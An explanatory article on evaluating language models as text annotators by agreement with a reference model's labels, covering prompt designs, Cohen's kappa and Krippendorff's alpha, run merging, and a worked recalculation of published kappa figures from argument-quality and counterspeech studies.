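# Scoring language models as annotators against a large open model's labels, and how prompting changes the agreement

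## What it means to score one model against another model's labels

Text annotation means attaching labels to pieces of writing, such as positive or negative for a product review, or hateful or harmless for a social media post. Researchers use these labels to count things and to train other software, and for a long time they had to pay people to supply them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do the same job. A researcher writes an instruction (the prompt), adds the text, and limits the model's answer to a fixed list of labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls models used this way "flexible text classifiers".

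Language models make mistakes when they label data, so researchers need a way to score their labels. The obvious way is to compare them with human labels, meaning any labels from crowd workers or experts, whether or not anyone treats those labels as correct. Some researchers also compare them with the labels of a large, capable model, or use that comparison instead. The model that supplies the standard is called the reference model, and a model scored against it is called a candidate model.

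The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items that both annotators label the same way. Many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label.

### One item, three prompts

Here are two invented arguments about bus fares.

- Argument A: "The city should make its buses free. Drivers lose time at every stop taking fares, so free buses would run faster."
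- Argument B: "The city should make its buses free. People who cannot afford a car still have to get to work."

A careful reader could defend answering A, B or Tie when asked which argument is logically stronger. Argument A gives a mechanism, but a faster bus isn't obviously worth the lost fare money. Argument B is based on a real need but gives no reason why a discount for low earners wouldn't meet it.

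This task is a pairwise comparison: the annotator sees two items and answers A, B or Tie. In the alternative, a pointwise rating, the annotator scores one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 for logical strength. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) uses both formats on replies to hateful posts and describes the trade-off. Ratings give each item a score, but annotators struggle to tell the middle values apart. Choosing between two items is easier but takes many more judgments. Fifty arguments need fifty ratings, or 1,225 comparisons if every argument is compared with every other. Ratings can also be converted into pairwise labels. If A gets a 4 and B a 3, the label is A, and equal scores make a Tie.

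The bus item can be given to a model with several kinds of prompt. The versions below follow the templates in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), in which models compared arguments from an online debate portal.

A **zero-shot prompt** contains instructions but no labelled examples. Here, the model receives a line announcing two arguments, instructions to decide which is "logically stronger" and to reply with only A, B or Tie, and then the two bus arguments.

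A **few-shot prompt** keeps those instructions and adds a few labelled examples, called demonstrations. Ocampo and colleagues used three per topic, one for each possible answer. For the bus item, the model would first receive three other pairs of arguments about free buses. One might pair a costed proposal with a bare slogan and give the answer A. Another would put the weak argument first and give the answer B, and the last would pair two equally thin slogans and give the answer Tie. They based their choice of demonstrations on human annotations, so some human judgment can enter the labelling through a few-shot prompt even when the final score compares only models.

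A **chain-of-thought prompt** asks the model to reason before it labels. For logical strength, the template lists three questions, which on the bus item come to this:

1. Which premise is more worthy of belief: that taking fares slows buses down, or that people without cars have to get to work?
2. Which premise bears more on whether buses should be free?
3. Which argument gives enough support to make its conclusion rational to draw?

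The prompt then adds "Let's think step by step" and, in the same sentence, tells the model to reply with only A, B or Tie. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model would write about each question before giving its label, and that text would influence the label. In this variant, label-only chain-of-thought, the model writes only the label. Any weighing of premises has to happen inside the computation that produces the label, and nobody can read it afterwards.

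Under each of the three prompts, a model gives a single label from a list of three. This shared format makes the scoring possible, because a few lines of code can compare one model's labels with those of another model or a crowd worker and count the matches.

### Why use a model as the standard

The first reason to use a model's labels is to avoid the cost and strain of labelling by hand. Ocampo and colleagues call manual evaluation of arguments at scale a major bottleneck, and Alali and colleagues point out that assessing replies to hate speech repeatedly exposes annotators to hateful content. However, *A Methodological Guide* warns that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for smaller projects once a team counts the hours spent writing and testing prompts.

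A model can also label every item, whereas people usually label only a sample. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, three of its authors labelled 100 generated texts by hand. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini-3-Pro label 3,000 web documents and scored other models against its labels on 17 properties of each document. That is 51,000 judgments, made under a rubric of about 8,000 words that a human annotator would first have to learn.

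The remaining reason, which applies only to open-weight models, is that someone who doubts the reference labels can rerun the labelling. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites findings that OpenAI's models may change even within one version, whereas researchers can download a particular release of an open-weight model with its weights frozen. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recounts an experiment in which language models varied more from run to run than human coders did, except for a locally installed, open-weight Llama model, which varied less than the humans. Ocampo's team and Alali's both used only open-weight models for reasons like these.

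Rerunning the labelling shows that the labels are stable. A model that wrongly prefers Argument A will, with luck, wrongly prefer it every time.

### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a candidate matches the reference on 80 percent of pairs. People use a figure like this to answer three different questions, and they don't always say which one.

An agreement score can show whether two models behave alike, even if neither is right. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, treated four open models as a pool of annotators and measured how far they agreed. Kappa was 0.71 when the models judged the sentiment of English reviews and 0.10 when they guessed the reviewer's age group. Their reason for measuring agreement was that annotators with different strengths are worth combining, while a vote among identical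 models adds nothing. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), versions of Llama, Olmo and Qwen received identical prompts and marked answers under three treatment categories, yet their average kappa was only 0.118. Llama put nearly every answer into two of the categories, while the other two models were generally stricter.

**Can a cheap model stand in for an expensive one?** Here the expensive model's labels are the target by definition. A team that would use them if it could afford to only needs to know how far a smaller model's labels depart from them. Idahl and colleagues trained small models to label web documents and scored them against Gemini-3-Pro. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 on a composite of several agreement measures, ahead of Gemini-3-Flash and much larger open models. Even the 0.6-billion version scored 0.729. The comparison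 somewhat favours the small models, because they had trained on labels that several leading models produced under the same rubric, while the general-purpose models had only a long prompt. This hardly matters to a buyer, who can still see roughly how much agreement is lost by saving money. The 4-billion model labels a million documents in about ten hours on one high-end GPU.

**Does the candidate label correctly?** Agreement with a reference model isn't enough to show how often the candidate is right. Suppose the reference is right on 70 of 100 pairs and the candidate matches it on 90. The candidate is then right on between 60 and 80 pairs, depending on which model is right on the ten where they disagree. Calculating this range requires the reference's accuracy, which can't be found by comparing the two models' labels. For a task like judging arguments, people have to check the reference's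 labels.

So we need human labels to answer the question about correctness, but not the questions about likeness and substitution. This distinction is easy to miss when "accuracy" is used for both kinds of comparison. *Sampling More, Getting Less* reports that an open-weight Qwen3.5 model, used as a judge of generated text, had 80.9 percent accuracy against human labels and 73.4 percent accuracy in a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first figure is evidence of whether the judge is right, at least as far as the human labels are, while the second measures how alike the two models are. The paper presents the two figures together as a sign that its judge approximates both human judgment and GPT-5.4, which is reasonable only because it made both comparisons. The 73.4 percent figure alone would show that the two models disagree on about a quarter of the texts, but not which model to believe.

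### A labeller for 23.6 billion web pages

The largest practical case here is Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents for training language models. Every document has labels in twelve categories, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning, so someone who wants a chemistry collection can filter by label without first building a chemistry detector. Nobody could label that many pages by hand, and a large model would have been too slow.

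Essential AI therefore used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to label a sample of about 100 million pages. It then trained EAI-Distill-0.5b, a model with half a billion parameters, to reproduce those labels. The smaller model ran 50 times faster than Qwen and labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 GPUs.

Essential AI scored each model by comparing its labels with those of two references, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages and 871 pages on science and technology (the STEM set). Each annotator could give a page one or two labels per category, since a page can be both a tutorial and a list of questions and answers. Two annotators agreed if they shared at least one label. The team corrected the agreement rate for chance, using a variant of Cohen's kappa, and averaged the results for the two references.

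The same score was also used earlier to choose the teacher. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger open model, scored highest, with a mean of 0.80 on both sets. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.74 on both but was much faster to run, so it became the teacher. The larger Qwen2.5-72B scored only 0.70. The table gives the scores of the teacher and of the small labeller trained on its labels.

| Category | Teacher, random pages | Labeller, random pages | Teacher, STEM pages | Labeller, STEM pages |
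|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, broad | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Subject, fine | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Subject, very fine | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge domain | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Cognitive process | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Document type, version 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Document type, version 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
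| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On average, this is good evidence that the labeller can serve as a substitute. It loses 0.03 on random pages and 0.01 on STEM pages, and the same half-billion-parameter model scored 0.00 before training. But the loss varies widely by category. Someone filtering by subject loses almost nothing, while someone trying to remove pages with leftover HTML code depends on the extraction artifacts category, where agreement on random pages falls from 0.74 to 0.27.

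Part of that drop comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. The uncorrected match rate on extraction artifacts fell less sharply, from 93 to 79 percent. On education level, the labeller matched the references on 98 percent of random pages and its teacher on 96 percent, yet the labeller has the lower kappa. Nearly all the labels in that category were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 91 percent agreement for the labeller, and kappa counts only agreement beyond that level.

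*Essential-Web* reports this score under the heading "correctness" and calls GPT-4o and Claude "gold" annotators. Strictly, the score measures how well the labels agree with those two models' labels. Averaging over two references reduces the effect of each model's quirks, but not of errors they share. Essential AI also had six people label some pages as a separate check on using models as references.

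Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the labelling, because the teacher and the labeller are both open-weight. Rerunning the scoring requires either continued access to the proprietary reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a saved copy of their labels.

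## Choosing the reference model and fixing its labels

The same reference model can label the same pair of arguments differently when the prompt changes, and sometimes on a second run of the same prompt. Fixing the reference labels therefore requires choosing the model, its prompt, the number of runs and how to merge them, and recording the exact model version. Every candidate is then compared with the resulting file of labels.

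Two studies from 2026 are useful examples because they tested the same twelve open-weight models but made most of these choices differently. Ocampo and colleagues compared arguments and used Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, as their reference. Alali and colleagues judged replies to hate speech (counterspeech) and used OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI.

### The two designs

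Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, collected the human labels for the arguments. They took 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from online debate portals and paid crowd workers to compare them in pairs, once for each of three qualities: logical, rhetorical (how well the argument speaks to an audience) and dialectical (how much it helps to settle a debate). They arranged each topic's arguments, 64 on average, in a ring of eight groups, and had workers compare each argument only with those in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. This took about 698 comparisons per topic, rather than the roughly 2,043 needed to compare every pair, and 13,952 in all for each quality.

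Only one worker judged each pair. Gienapp and colleagues had tested this approach on an older dataset in which five workers had judged every pair. Using one judgment per pair and the same eight-group ring, they got a ranking that correlated 0.82 with the ranking from the full data. That's a good tradeoff for a ranking, where errors on single pairs tend to average out. It's less suitable for scoring a model pair by pair, because a worker's mistake then counts as the right answer, and with one worker per pair nobody can measure how often that happens.

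Ocampo and colleagues gave all these pairs to every model. They compared the labels directly and also turned each model's labels into Bradley-Terry scores, which estimate each argument's strength from its wins and losses. An argument with twice the strength of another should beat it in two comparisons out of three.

The human labels for the replies come from five experts recruited for *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), all of whom had published papers or written theses on hate speech and counterspeech. They rated relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and suitableness, meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it, from 1 to 3. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), rose from 0.473 in the first round to 0.681 after the second. Those figures are for model-written replies, while Alali and colleagues evaluated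 1,400 replies written by people.

Alali's team converted the experts' ratings of individual replies into A, B or Tie labels for pairs, so no expert compared two replies directly. The pairs were either replies to the same hateful post or replies to different posts that shared a target group and a strategy. The experts had given 1,324 of 1,397 replies a 1 or a 2 for coherence, so about half of the coherence pairs were Ties.

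The table lists the rest. Temperature controls how random a model's answer is. At 0 the model gives its most probable label, and at 1 the software samples a label according to the model's probabilities.

| | Arguments | Replies to hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,271 arguments on 20 topics | 1,400 replies to 1,056 posts |
| Pairs | 13,952 for each of three qualities | up to 454 on the same post and 7,047 on different posts, for each of four qualities |
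| Human labels | one crowd worker per pair | pairs derived from expert ratings |
| Models | twelve, from 7 to 141 billion parameters | the same twelve |
| Prompts | zero-shot, few-shot, label-only chain-of-thought | the same three types |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Runs | three, merged by vote | no repeats reported |
| Demonstrations for pairs | three per topic, from the evaluated pairs | three per target group, from outside the evaluated replies |
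| Reference model | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
| Reference's prompt | always few-shot | same type as the candidate's |

### Which model

Both teams used human labels to choose the reference model, which is better than picking the biggest or best-known model without testing it. Ocampo and colleagues tested twelve models with three prompts each, and of these 36 configurations, Llama 3.3 70B with few-shot prompting came first on every measure. It matched the crowd on 52.93 percent of pairs, and its ranking of the arguments had a rank correlation of 0.477 with the crowd's.

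The winning configuration led by only a small margin. When the team recomputed the scores on 10,000 random resamples of the data, they couldn't distinguish its performance from that of Llama with chain-of-thought or Qwen2.5 72B with zero-shot or few-shot prompting. Any of the four configurations could therefore reasonably have been the reference. An easy check is to rescore the candidates against Qwen's existing labels and see whether their order changes.

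Alali and colleagues averaged each model's kappa with the experts over all prompts and qualities. OLMo 2 32B came first on ratings (0.056) and on pairs from the same post (0.107), and third on pairs from different posts (0.051), behind Mixtral 8×22B and Qwen2.5 72B. On pairs from the same post, it beat Qwen2.5 72B (0.101), Llama 3.3 70B (0.082) and the 104-billion-parameter Command R+ (0.073), which are two to three times its size.

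These numbers are low and close together. The team's 95 percent interval for one of Qwen's kappas, on coherence, is about 0.10 wide, so a lead of 0.006 between averages could easily be noise. The lead on ratings also depends on suitableness, where no model clearly beat random scoring. Without suitableness, Qwen2.5 72B averages 0.077 and OLMo 0.073. OLMo was a defensible choice, but a slightly different way of averaging would have put another model first.

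Larger models generally do better. On pairs from different posts, the larger model of a family agreed better with the experts in 59 of 72 comparisons. But size is a poor way to pick a single model. On the arguments, Qwen2.5 7B with few-shot prompting matched the crowd on 49.57 percent of pairs, more than the 104-billion-parameter Command R+ did under any prompt. Success on one task also doesn't carry over to another. OLMo 2 32B never got above 45.29 percent on the arguments, well behind Llama.

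Both teams used human labels to pick their reference model, and did so on the same items they then used for scoring. The winner among 36 entries has usually had a little luck, so its match rate with people on those items overstates how well it would do on new ones. With nearly 14,000 pairs the effect of luck is small, since sampling error on a 53 percent match rate is roughly one percentage point either way. With 454 pairs the sampling error is between four and five points.

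The remedy is to choose the reference model on some topics and score the candidates on the rest. The split has to be by topic because each argument appears in about 22 pairs, so a random split of the pairs would put most arguments on both sides.

Training data can also matter to the choice of reference model, because the crowd's labels have been public since 2020 and a model may have been trained on them. Ocampo and colleagues point out that OLMo is the only model family in the argument study with fully open training data, so it is the only one an outsider could check.

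Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024 and OLMo 2 32B from March 2025, and newer open-weight models have overtaken both. A team starting now should run the same comparison on current models instead of adopting these two.

### Which prompt

Changing the reference model's prompt in effect changes the reference. In the argument study, Llama's zero-shot and few-shot labels match on 84.45 percent of pairs, so the prompt alone changes about one label in six.

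Ocampo and colleagues compared every candidate with Llama's few-shot labels, whatever the candidate's prompt. Alali and colleagues matched the reference's prompt type to the candidate's, comparing zero-shot candidates with OLMo's zero-shot labels, few-shot candidates with its few-shot labels, and so on.

For the two bus-fare arguments discussed earlier, suppose a candidate answers A under every prompt, while the reference answers B with a zero-shot prompt and A with a few-shot prompt. Under the matched design, the candidate disagrees with the reference in the zero-shot comparison and agrees in the few-shot one, although its answer never changed. Under the fixed few-shot design, it agrees both times, which is the right result for measuring how the prompt affects the candidate.

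Because the reference labels are fixed, a candidate's score can change only if its own labels change, which isolates the effect of its prompt. However, this setup favours few-shot candidates, which get the same three demonstrations as the reference. If the winning arguments in those demonstrations happen to be the longer ones, both models may favour longer arguments, and their agreement would rise without either getting better at judging arguments.

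A matched reference removes that bias because both models always get the same type of prompt. It measures how closely two models agree under the same instructions, which suited Alali's team, who wanted to compare how well models agree with each other and with experts. But switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompts can change both models' labels, so the difference between the two matched scores doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate's prompt.

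A team that has run every model under all three prompts doesn't have to choose a single reference prompt. It can score each candidate prompt against each reference prompt in a three-by-three grid with almost no extra work. If few-shot candidates score highest only against the few-shot reference, the shared demonstrations are probably the reason.

A separate problem is that Ocampo and colleagues drew their demonstrations from the same pairs that the models then had to label. They wanted clear-cut examples, so for each topic they took three pairs: the one where A beat B by the largest gap in the crowd's scores, the one where B beat A by the largest gap, and the one with the closest scores among those the crowd had called a Tie.

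The prompt therefore contained the answers for 60 pairs per quality, or 0.43 percent of the total. This leak is large enough to matter because few-shot Llama's agreement with the crowd was only 0.60 percentage points higher than zero-shot Llama's, and 0.50 points higher than that of Llama with chain-of-thought. The leak can't explain the whole lead, though, and Llama would surely have got some of those easy pairs right anyway.

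The leak also affects pairs beyond those 60. Three demonstrations contain up to six arguments, each of which appears in about 22 pairs. In up to 130 of a topic's 698 pairs, nearly a fifth, the few-shot prompt therefore already shows one of the two arguments winning, losing or tying. Many of these are the topic's strongest and weakest arguments, for which one result is a good predictor of the next. The published figures don't show how much this helped. With a fixed few-shot reference, the leak can also raise the agreement between models, because every few-shot candidate gets the same hints as the reference.

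Alali and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their demonstrations from model-written replies and testing only on human-written ones. This trade-off seems reasonable, though they acknowledge that the demonstrations may then differ in style from the test replies, which could hurt few-shot prompting.

Llama and a crowd worker may also disagree because they were asked different questions. Gienapp's team asked the workers which text would be "more useful in a debate", but asked the models which argument was "dialectically stronger".

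Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured how much such changes can matter by asking models to choose between two descriptions of business models. Asking which business was more likely to succeed and asking which was the better idea produced almost the same answers. Asking which description was better written moved the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points. Rearranging the clauses of the question while keeping its meaning moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. The study used a single pair of descriptions, so the sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere, but giving the model the same question that the people answered is a simple precaution.

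### How many runs, and how to merge them

Suppose a model gives the bus-fare pair probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for Tie. At temperature 0 the label is A, which doesn't show that the choice was close. At temperature 1 a single run has a 60 percent chance of giving A.

Ocampo and colleagues ran every configuration three times at temperature 1. The final label was A or B if either came up at least twice, and Tie otherwise. With the probabilities above, the final label is A 64.8 percent of the time, B 21.6 percent and Tie 13.6 percent, so three runs are only slightly steadier than one. The rule also produces more Ties than a single run would, because a split between A, B and Tie counts as a Tie.

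This happened often with Mistral 22B. Under the few-shot prompt, its three runs split three ways on 1,081 pairs, averaged over the three qualities, and its merged labels contained 1,232 Ties. Nearly nine in ten of its Ties therefore came from disagreement between runs rather than from two runs judging the arguments equal. Anyone who merges runs this way should count the splits separately.

More runs would help. For tasks with a single label, Camuffo and colleagues set a minimum of ten runs for each of three prompt wordings, and recommend twenty runs of each of three to five wordings on two models. The low end of that recommendation is 120 labels per pair, compared with the three that Ocampo's team had. For the Ocampo team's data, that comes to about five million labels for the reference alone, slightly more than the team collected for all 36 configurations together. With an open-weight model,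 it is usually possible to read the probability of each permitted label directly from one pass instead of estimating it from twenty runs of the same prompt.

Ocampo and colleagues measured agreement among the three runs, again with Krippendorff's alpha. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93 with zero-shot prompting, 1.00 with few-shot and 0.93 with chain-of-thought. Mistral 22B scored 0.16, 0.16 and 0.11. Under the few-shot prompt, Llama gave each of the 13,952 pairs the same label in all three runs, for all three qualities, while Mistral 22B did so for 35 percent of pairs. A model as unstable as Mistral 22B would make a poor reference, since repeating the labelling would produce different labels.

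Llama's perfect score is somewhat suspect, though. At temperature 1, it means either that the model put nearly all its probability on one label for every pair, or that the runs weren't independent. Runs can be identical when the software starts each one from the same random seed, and the team reports no seeds.

The results for OLMo 2 32B with few-shot prompting make the second explanation more plausible. Their mean and standard deviation are consistent only if labels changed between runs on 7,926 pairs, more than half the total, for one quality and on none for the other two. It's hard to see why a model's labels would be so unstable for one quality and completely stable for the others. Until someone reruns Llama with different seeds, the 1.00 is weak evidence of stability.

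Temperature 0, which Alali and colleagues used, removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Camuffo and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question 100 times and recorded the probability that it would choose the first business, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that the spread persists at temperature 0 and attribute it to hardware and rounding. It wouldn't change the temperature-0 label in this case, because the first business always had the higher probability, but a similar spread would change the label on pairs where the probabilities are nearly even.

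Even a model whose labels really are stable can be inaccurate. Mistral 7B gave identical labels in all three runs under every prompt, but when it judged logic with the chain-of-thought prompt, it labelled 92 percent of the pairs Ties, while the crowd labelled 14 percent Ties. Across the three qualities, its labels under that prompt matched the crowd's on 22 percent of pairs, fewer than the 36 percent that random labels matched. A majority vote can't correct this bias towards Tie because every run shares it. Mistral 22B was less consistent between runs but matched the crowd on 42 to 43 percent of pairs.

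Comparing two models can sometimes reveal a disagreement that rerunning one of them can't. When Camuffo's team asked six models to choose between the two businesses twenty times each, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the first every time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the second 85 percent of the time. Each looks fairly consistent alone, but the choice of reference would have decided the label.

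### What to record

"Llama 70B" is ambiguous because Meta has released several Llama models of that size. Both 2026 studies give the models' full names on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. The name OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct includes the release month, March 2025. But the files behind a name can change, so it is safer to also record the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the files.

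Camuffo and colleagues also advise researchers to record the provider, the date and the numerical precision. Precision matters because people often round a large model's parameters to fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, and the rounding can change the labels of borderline items. They also recommend relabelling a fixed set of items before and after any change of version or precision, so that researchers can spot a shift in the labels immediately.

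The prompts, demonstrations, temperature, seeds and merging rule belong in the same record, along with the labels from each run, since merged labels don't show where the runs disagreed. Ocampo's team published its prompts, demonstrations and code, and released the models' labels under a licence that allows reuse. The labels are the most useful part because they let a researcher score a new candidate against the same standard without running Llama.

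## Computing the agreement score and checking it

Once the reference labels are fixed, a few lines of code can score a candidate. Mistakes in that code are easy to make and hard to spot from the kappa value alone. The table below contains invented data for 100 pairs of arguments and is small enough to check by hand.

| | Reference: A | Reference: B | Reference: Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
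| Candidate: A | 40 | 8 | 7 | 55 |
| Candidate: B | 7 | 25 | 3 | 35 |
| Candidate: Tie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

### From the table to a score

Percent agreement is the diagonal: 40 + 25 + 5 = 70 matches in 100 pairs, or 70 percent.

Some of those matches would happen anyway. The candidate answers A 55 percent of the time and the reference 50 percent, so if the candidate dealt out its labels at random, both would land on A in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5 percent of pairs. The same sum gives 12.25 percent for B and 1.5 percent for Tie, which makes 41.25 percent in all. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

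$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the chance agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items to which the two annotators give label $k$. For the table, kappa is (0.70 − 0.4125) / (1 − 0.4125) = 0.49. Swapping the candidate and the reference doesn't change kappa, so computing it doesn't require assuming that either one's labels are correct.

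Alali and colleagues use a 1977 convention in which a kappa of up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. These cut-offs are arbitrary. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* uses 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement between human annotators and notes that many texts require 0.80.

Plain kappa suits labels with no order. On a 1-to-5 rating scale it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, so Alali's team used linear-weighted kappa for ratings, which charges each disagreement by its size:

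$\kappa_l = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, p_i q_j}$

The numerator is the average gap between the two ratings, where $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one annotator rates $i$ and the other rates $j$. The denominator is the average gap expected by chance.

A model can rank replies in the same order as an expert and still have a low weighted kappa. Suppose an expert rates five replies 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and a model rates them 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. The order is the same, but the average gap is 2, which is also the gap expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is 0. The counterspeech data contain a milder example. Rank correlation measures whether two annotators put items in the same order, where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse. When Mixtral 8×22B rated aggressiveness with a zero-shot prompt, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.431, but its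 weighted kappa was only 0.069. Its ratings could be of some use for picking the least aggressive replies, but not for work that needs its scores to mean the same thing as the experts' scores.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels:

$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$

For unordered labels, $D_o$ is how often two labels on the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. In the table above, the pool has 105 As, 70 Bs and 25 Ties. Two labels drawn at random differ 58.9 percent of the time, and two labels on the same item differ 30 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.589 = 0.49, the same as kappa to two decimals.

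The same calculation reproduces the alpha of 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B's three zero-shot runs on the arguments. The runs gave identical labels on 95.10 percent of pairs. On the other 4.90 percent, one run differed from the other two, so two of the three pairings of runs disagreed. The average disagreement was therefore 3.3 percent, compared with about 49 percent expected from the model's label frequencies. This gives an alpha of 1 − 0.033/0.49 = 0.93.

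### From pairs to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model behind the argument study's rankings assumes that argument $i$, with strength $s_i$, beats argument $j$ with probability

$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$

To fit the model, the software finds each argument's strength. It starts with all strengths equal, raises those of arguments that won more often than predicted, lowers the rest, and repeats until each argument's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An argument that faced strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one with the same record against weaker opponents. Ties need an extra rule, such as counting each tie as half a win for both arguments.

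A model's labels can match the crowd's fairly often and still produce a worthless ranking. For example, a model that always answers B matches the crowd on about 41 percent of pairs, because the crowd answered B that often. But each argument wins exactly as often as it came second in the prompt, which has nothing to do with its quality, so the rank correlation with the crowd will be close to 0.

OLMo 2 7B came close to doing this under the few-shot prompt, answering B on between 86 and 94 percent of pairs, depending on the quality. It matched the crowd on 44.51 percent, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.10 with the crowd's. Ocampo and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.401 for it and attributed the mismatch between that figure and the ranking to B being the crowd's answer about 40 percent of the time. This explains the percent agreement but not the kappa, because kappa subtracts matches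 of this kind.

### An annotator that must score zero

A quick test for any kappa code is to score an annotator that gives every item the same label. If the annotator always answers A, its share of A is 1 and its other shares are 0, so the chance agreement $p_e$ equals the reference's share of A. The observed agreement also equals that share, so the numerator and kappa are both zero. If the code returns anything else, it has a bug or isn't computing Cohen's kappa.

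Alali and colleagues ran this check, reported an agreement score of 0 and explained why. The check mattered because Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 configurations. On suitableness, the experts gave a 1 to 693 of 1,386 replies, so a model that always gives a 1 matches them exactly half the time, and percent agreement would have made it look passable.

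They added a second baseline of random answers to show how large a kappa chance alone can produce. Kappa for these answers scatters around 0. From 2,000 random draws, they took the upper end of the range that held 95 percent of the kappa values as a threshold. It was between 0.062 and 0.082 for pairs of replies to the same post, and about 0.016 for the far more numerous pairs from different posts. Of the 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality, 63 exceeded the threshold on same-post pairs and 65 on different-post pairs.

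The argument study fails the test. For logic, its majority baseline, which always answers A, has a published agreement of 48.28 percent and a published kappa of 0.442. Random answers have 35.64 percent and 0.288. Solving the kappa formula for the chance agreement behind the majority figures gives

$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.4828 - 0.442}{1 - 0.442} = 0.073$

The chance agreement should be 0.446, because the crowd answered A on 44.60 percent of the logic pairs. No candidate could have a chance agreement of 0.073 on this data, because even one that always answered Tie, the crowd's rarest label, would match the crowd on 14.4 percent of the pairs.

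The paper's appendix lists how often the crowd and each model gave each label, and this is enough to redo the calculation. For logic, the crowd's shares are 44.6 percent A, 41.0 percent B and 14.4 percent Tie. Few-shot Llama 3.3 70B's shares are 64.7, 31.4 and 3.8 percent. The chance agreement is

$0.446 \times 0.647 + 0.410 \times 0.314 + 0.144 \times 0.038 = 0.423$

For logic, the published agreement of 53.00 percent gives a kappa of (0.530 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) = 0.19, but the paper reports 0.493. The same calculation gives 0.20 for rhetoric and 0.19 for dialectic. The table repeats it for some other configurations, averaged over the three qualities. None of the figures in the table's last two columns appear in the paper.

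| Labels compared | Published agreement | Published kappa | Chance agreement from label counts | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B few-shot and crowd | 52.93% | 0.493 | 41.8% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B zero-shot and crowd | 50.82% | 0.467 | 39.9% | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B few-shot and crowd | 44.51% | 0.401 | 40.7% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B zero-shot and few-shot | 84.45% | 0.831 | 50.8% | 0.68 |
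| Qwen2.5 7B few-shot and Llama 3.3 70B few-shot | 71.64% | 0.693 | 53.3% | 0.39 |

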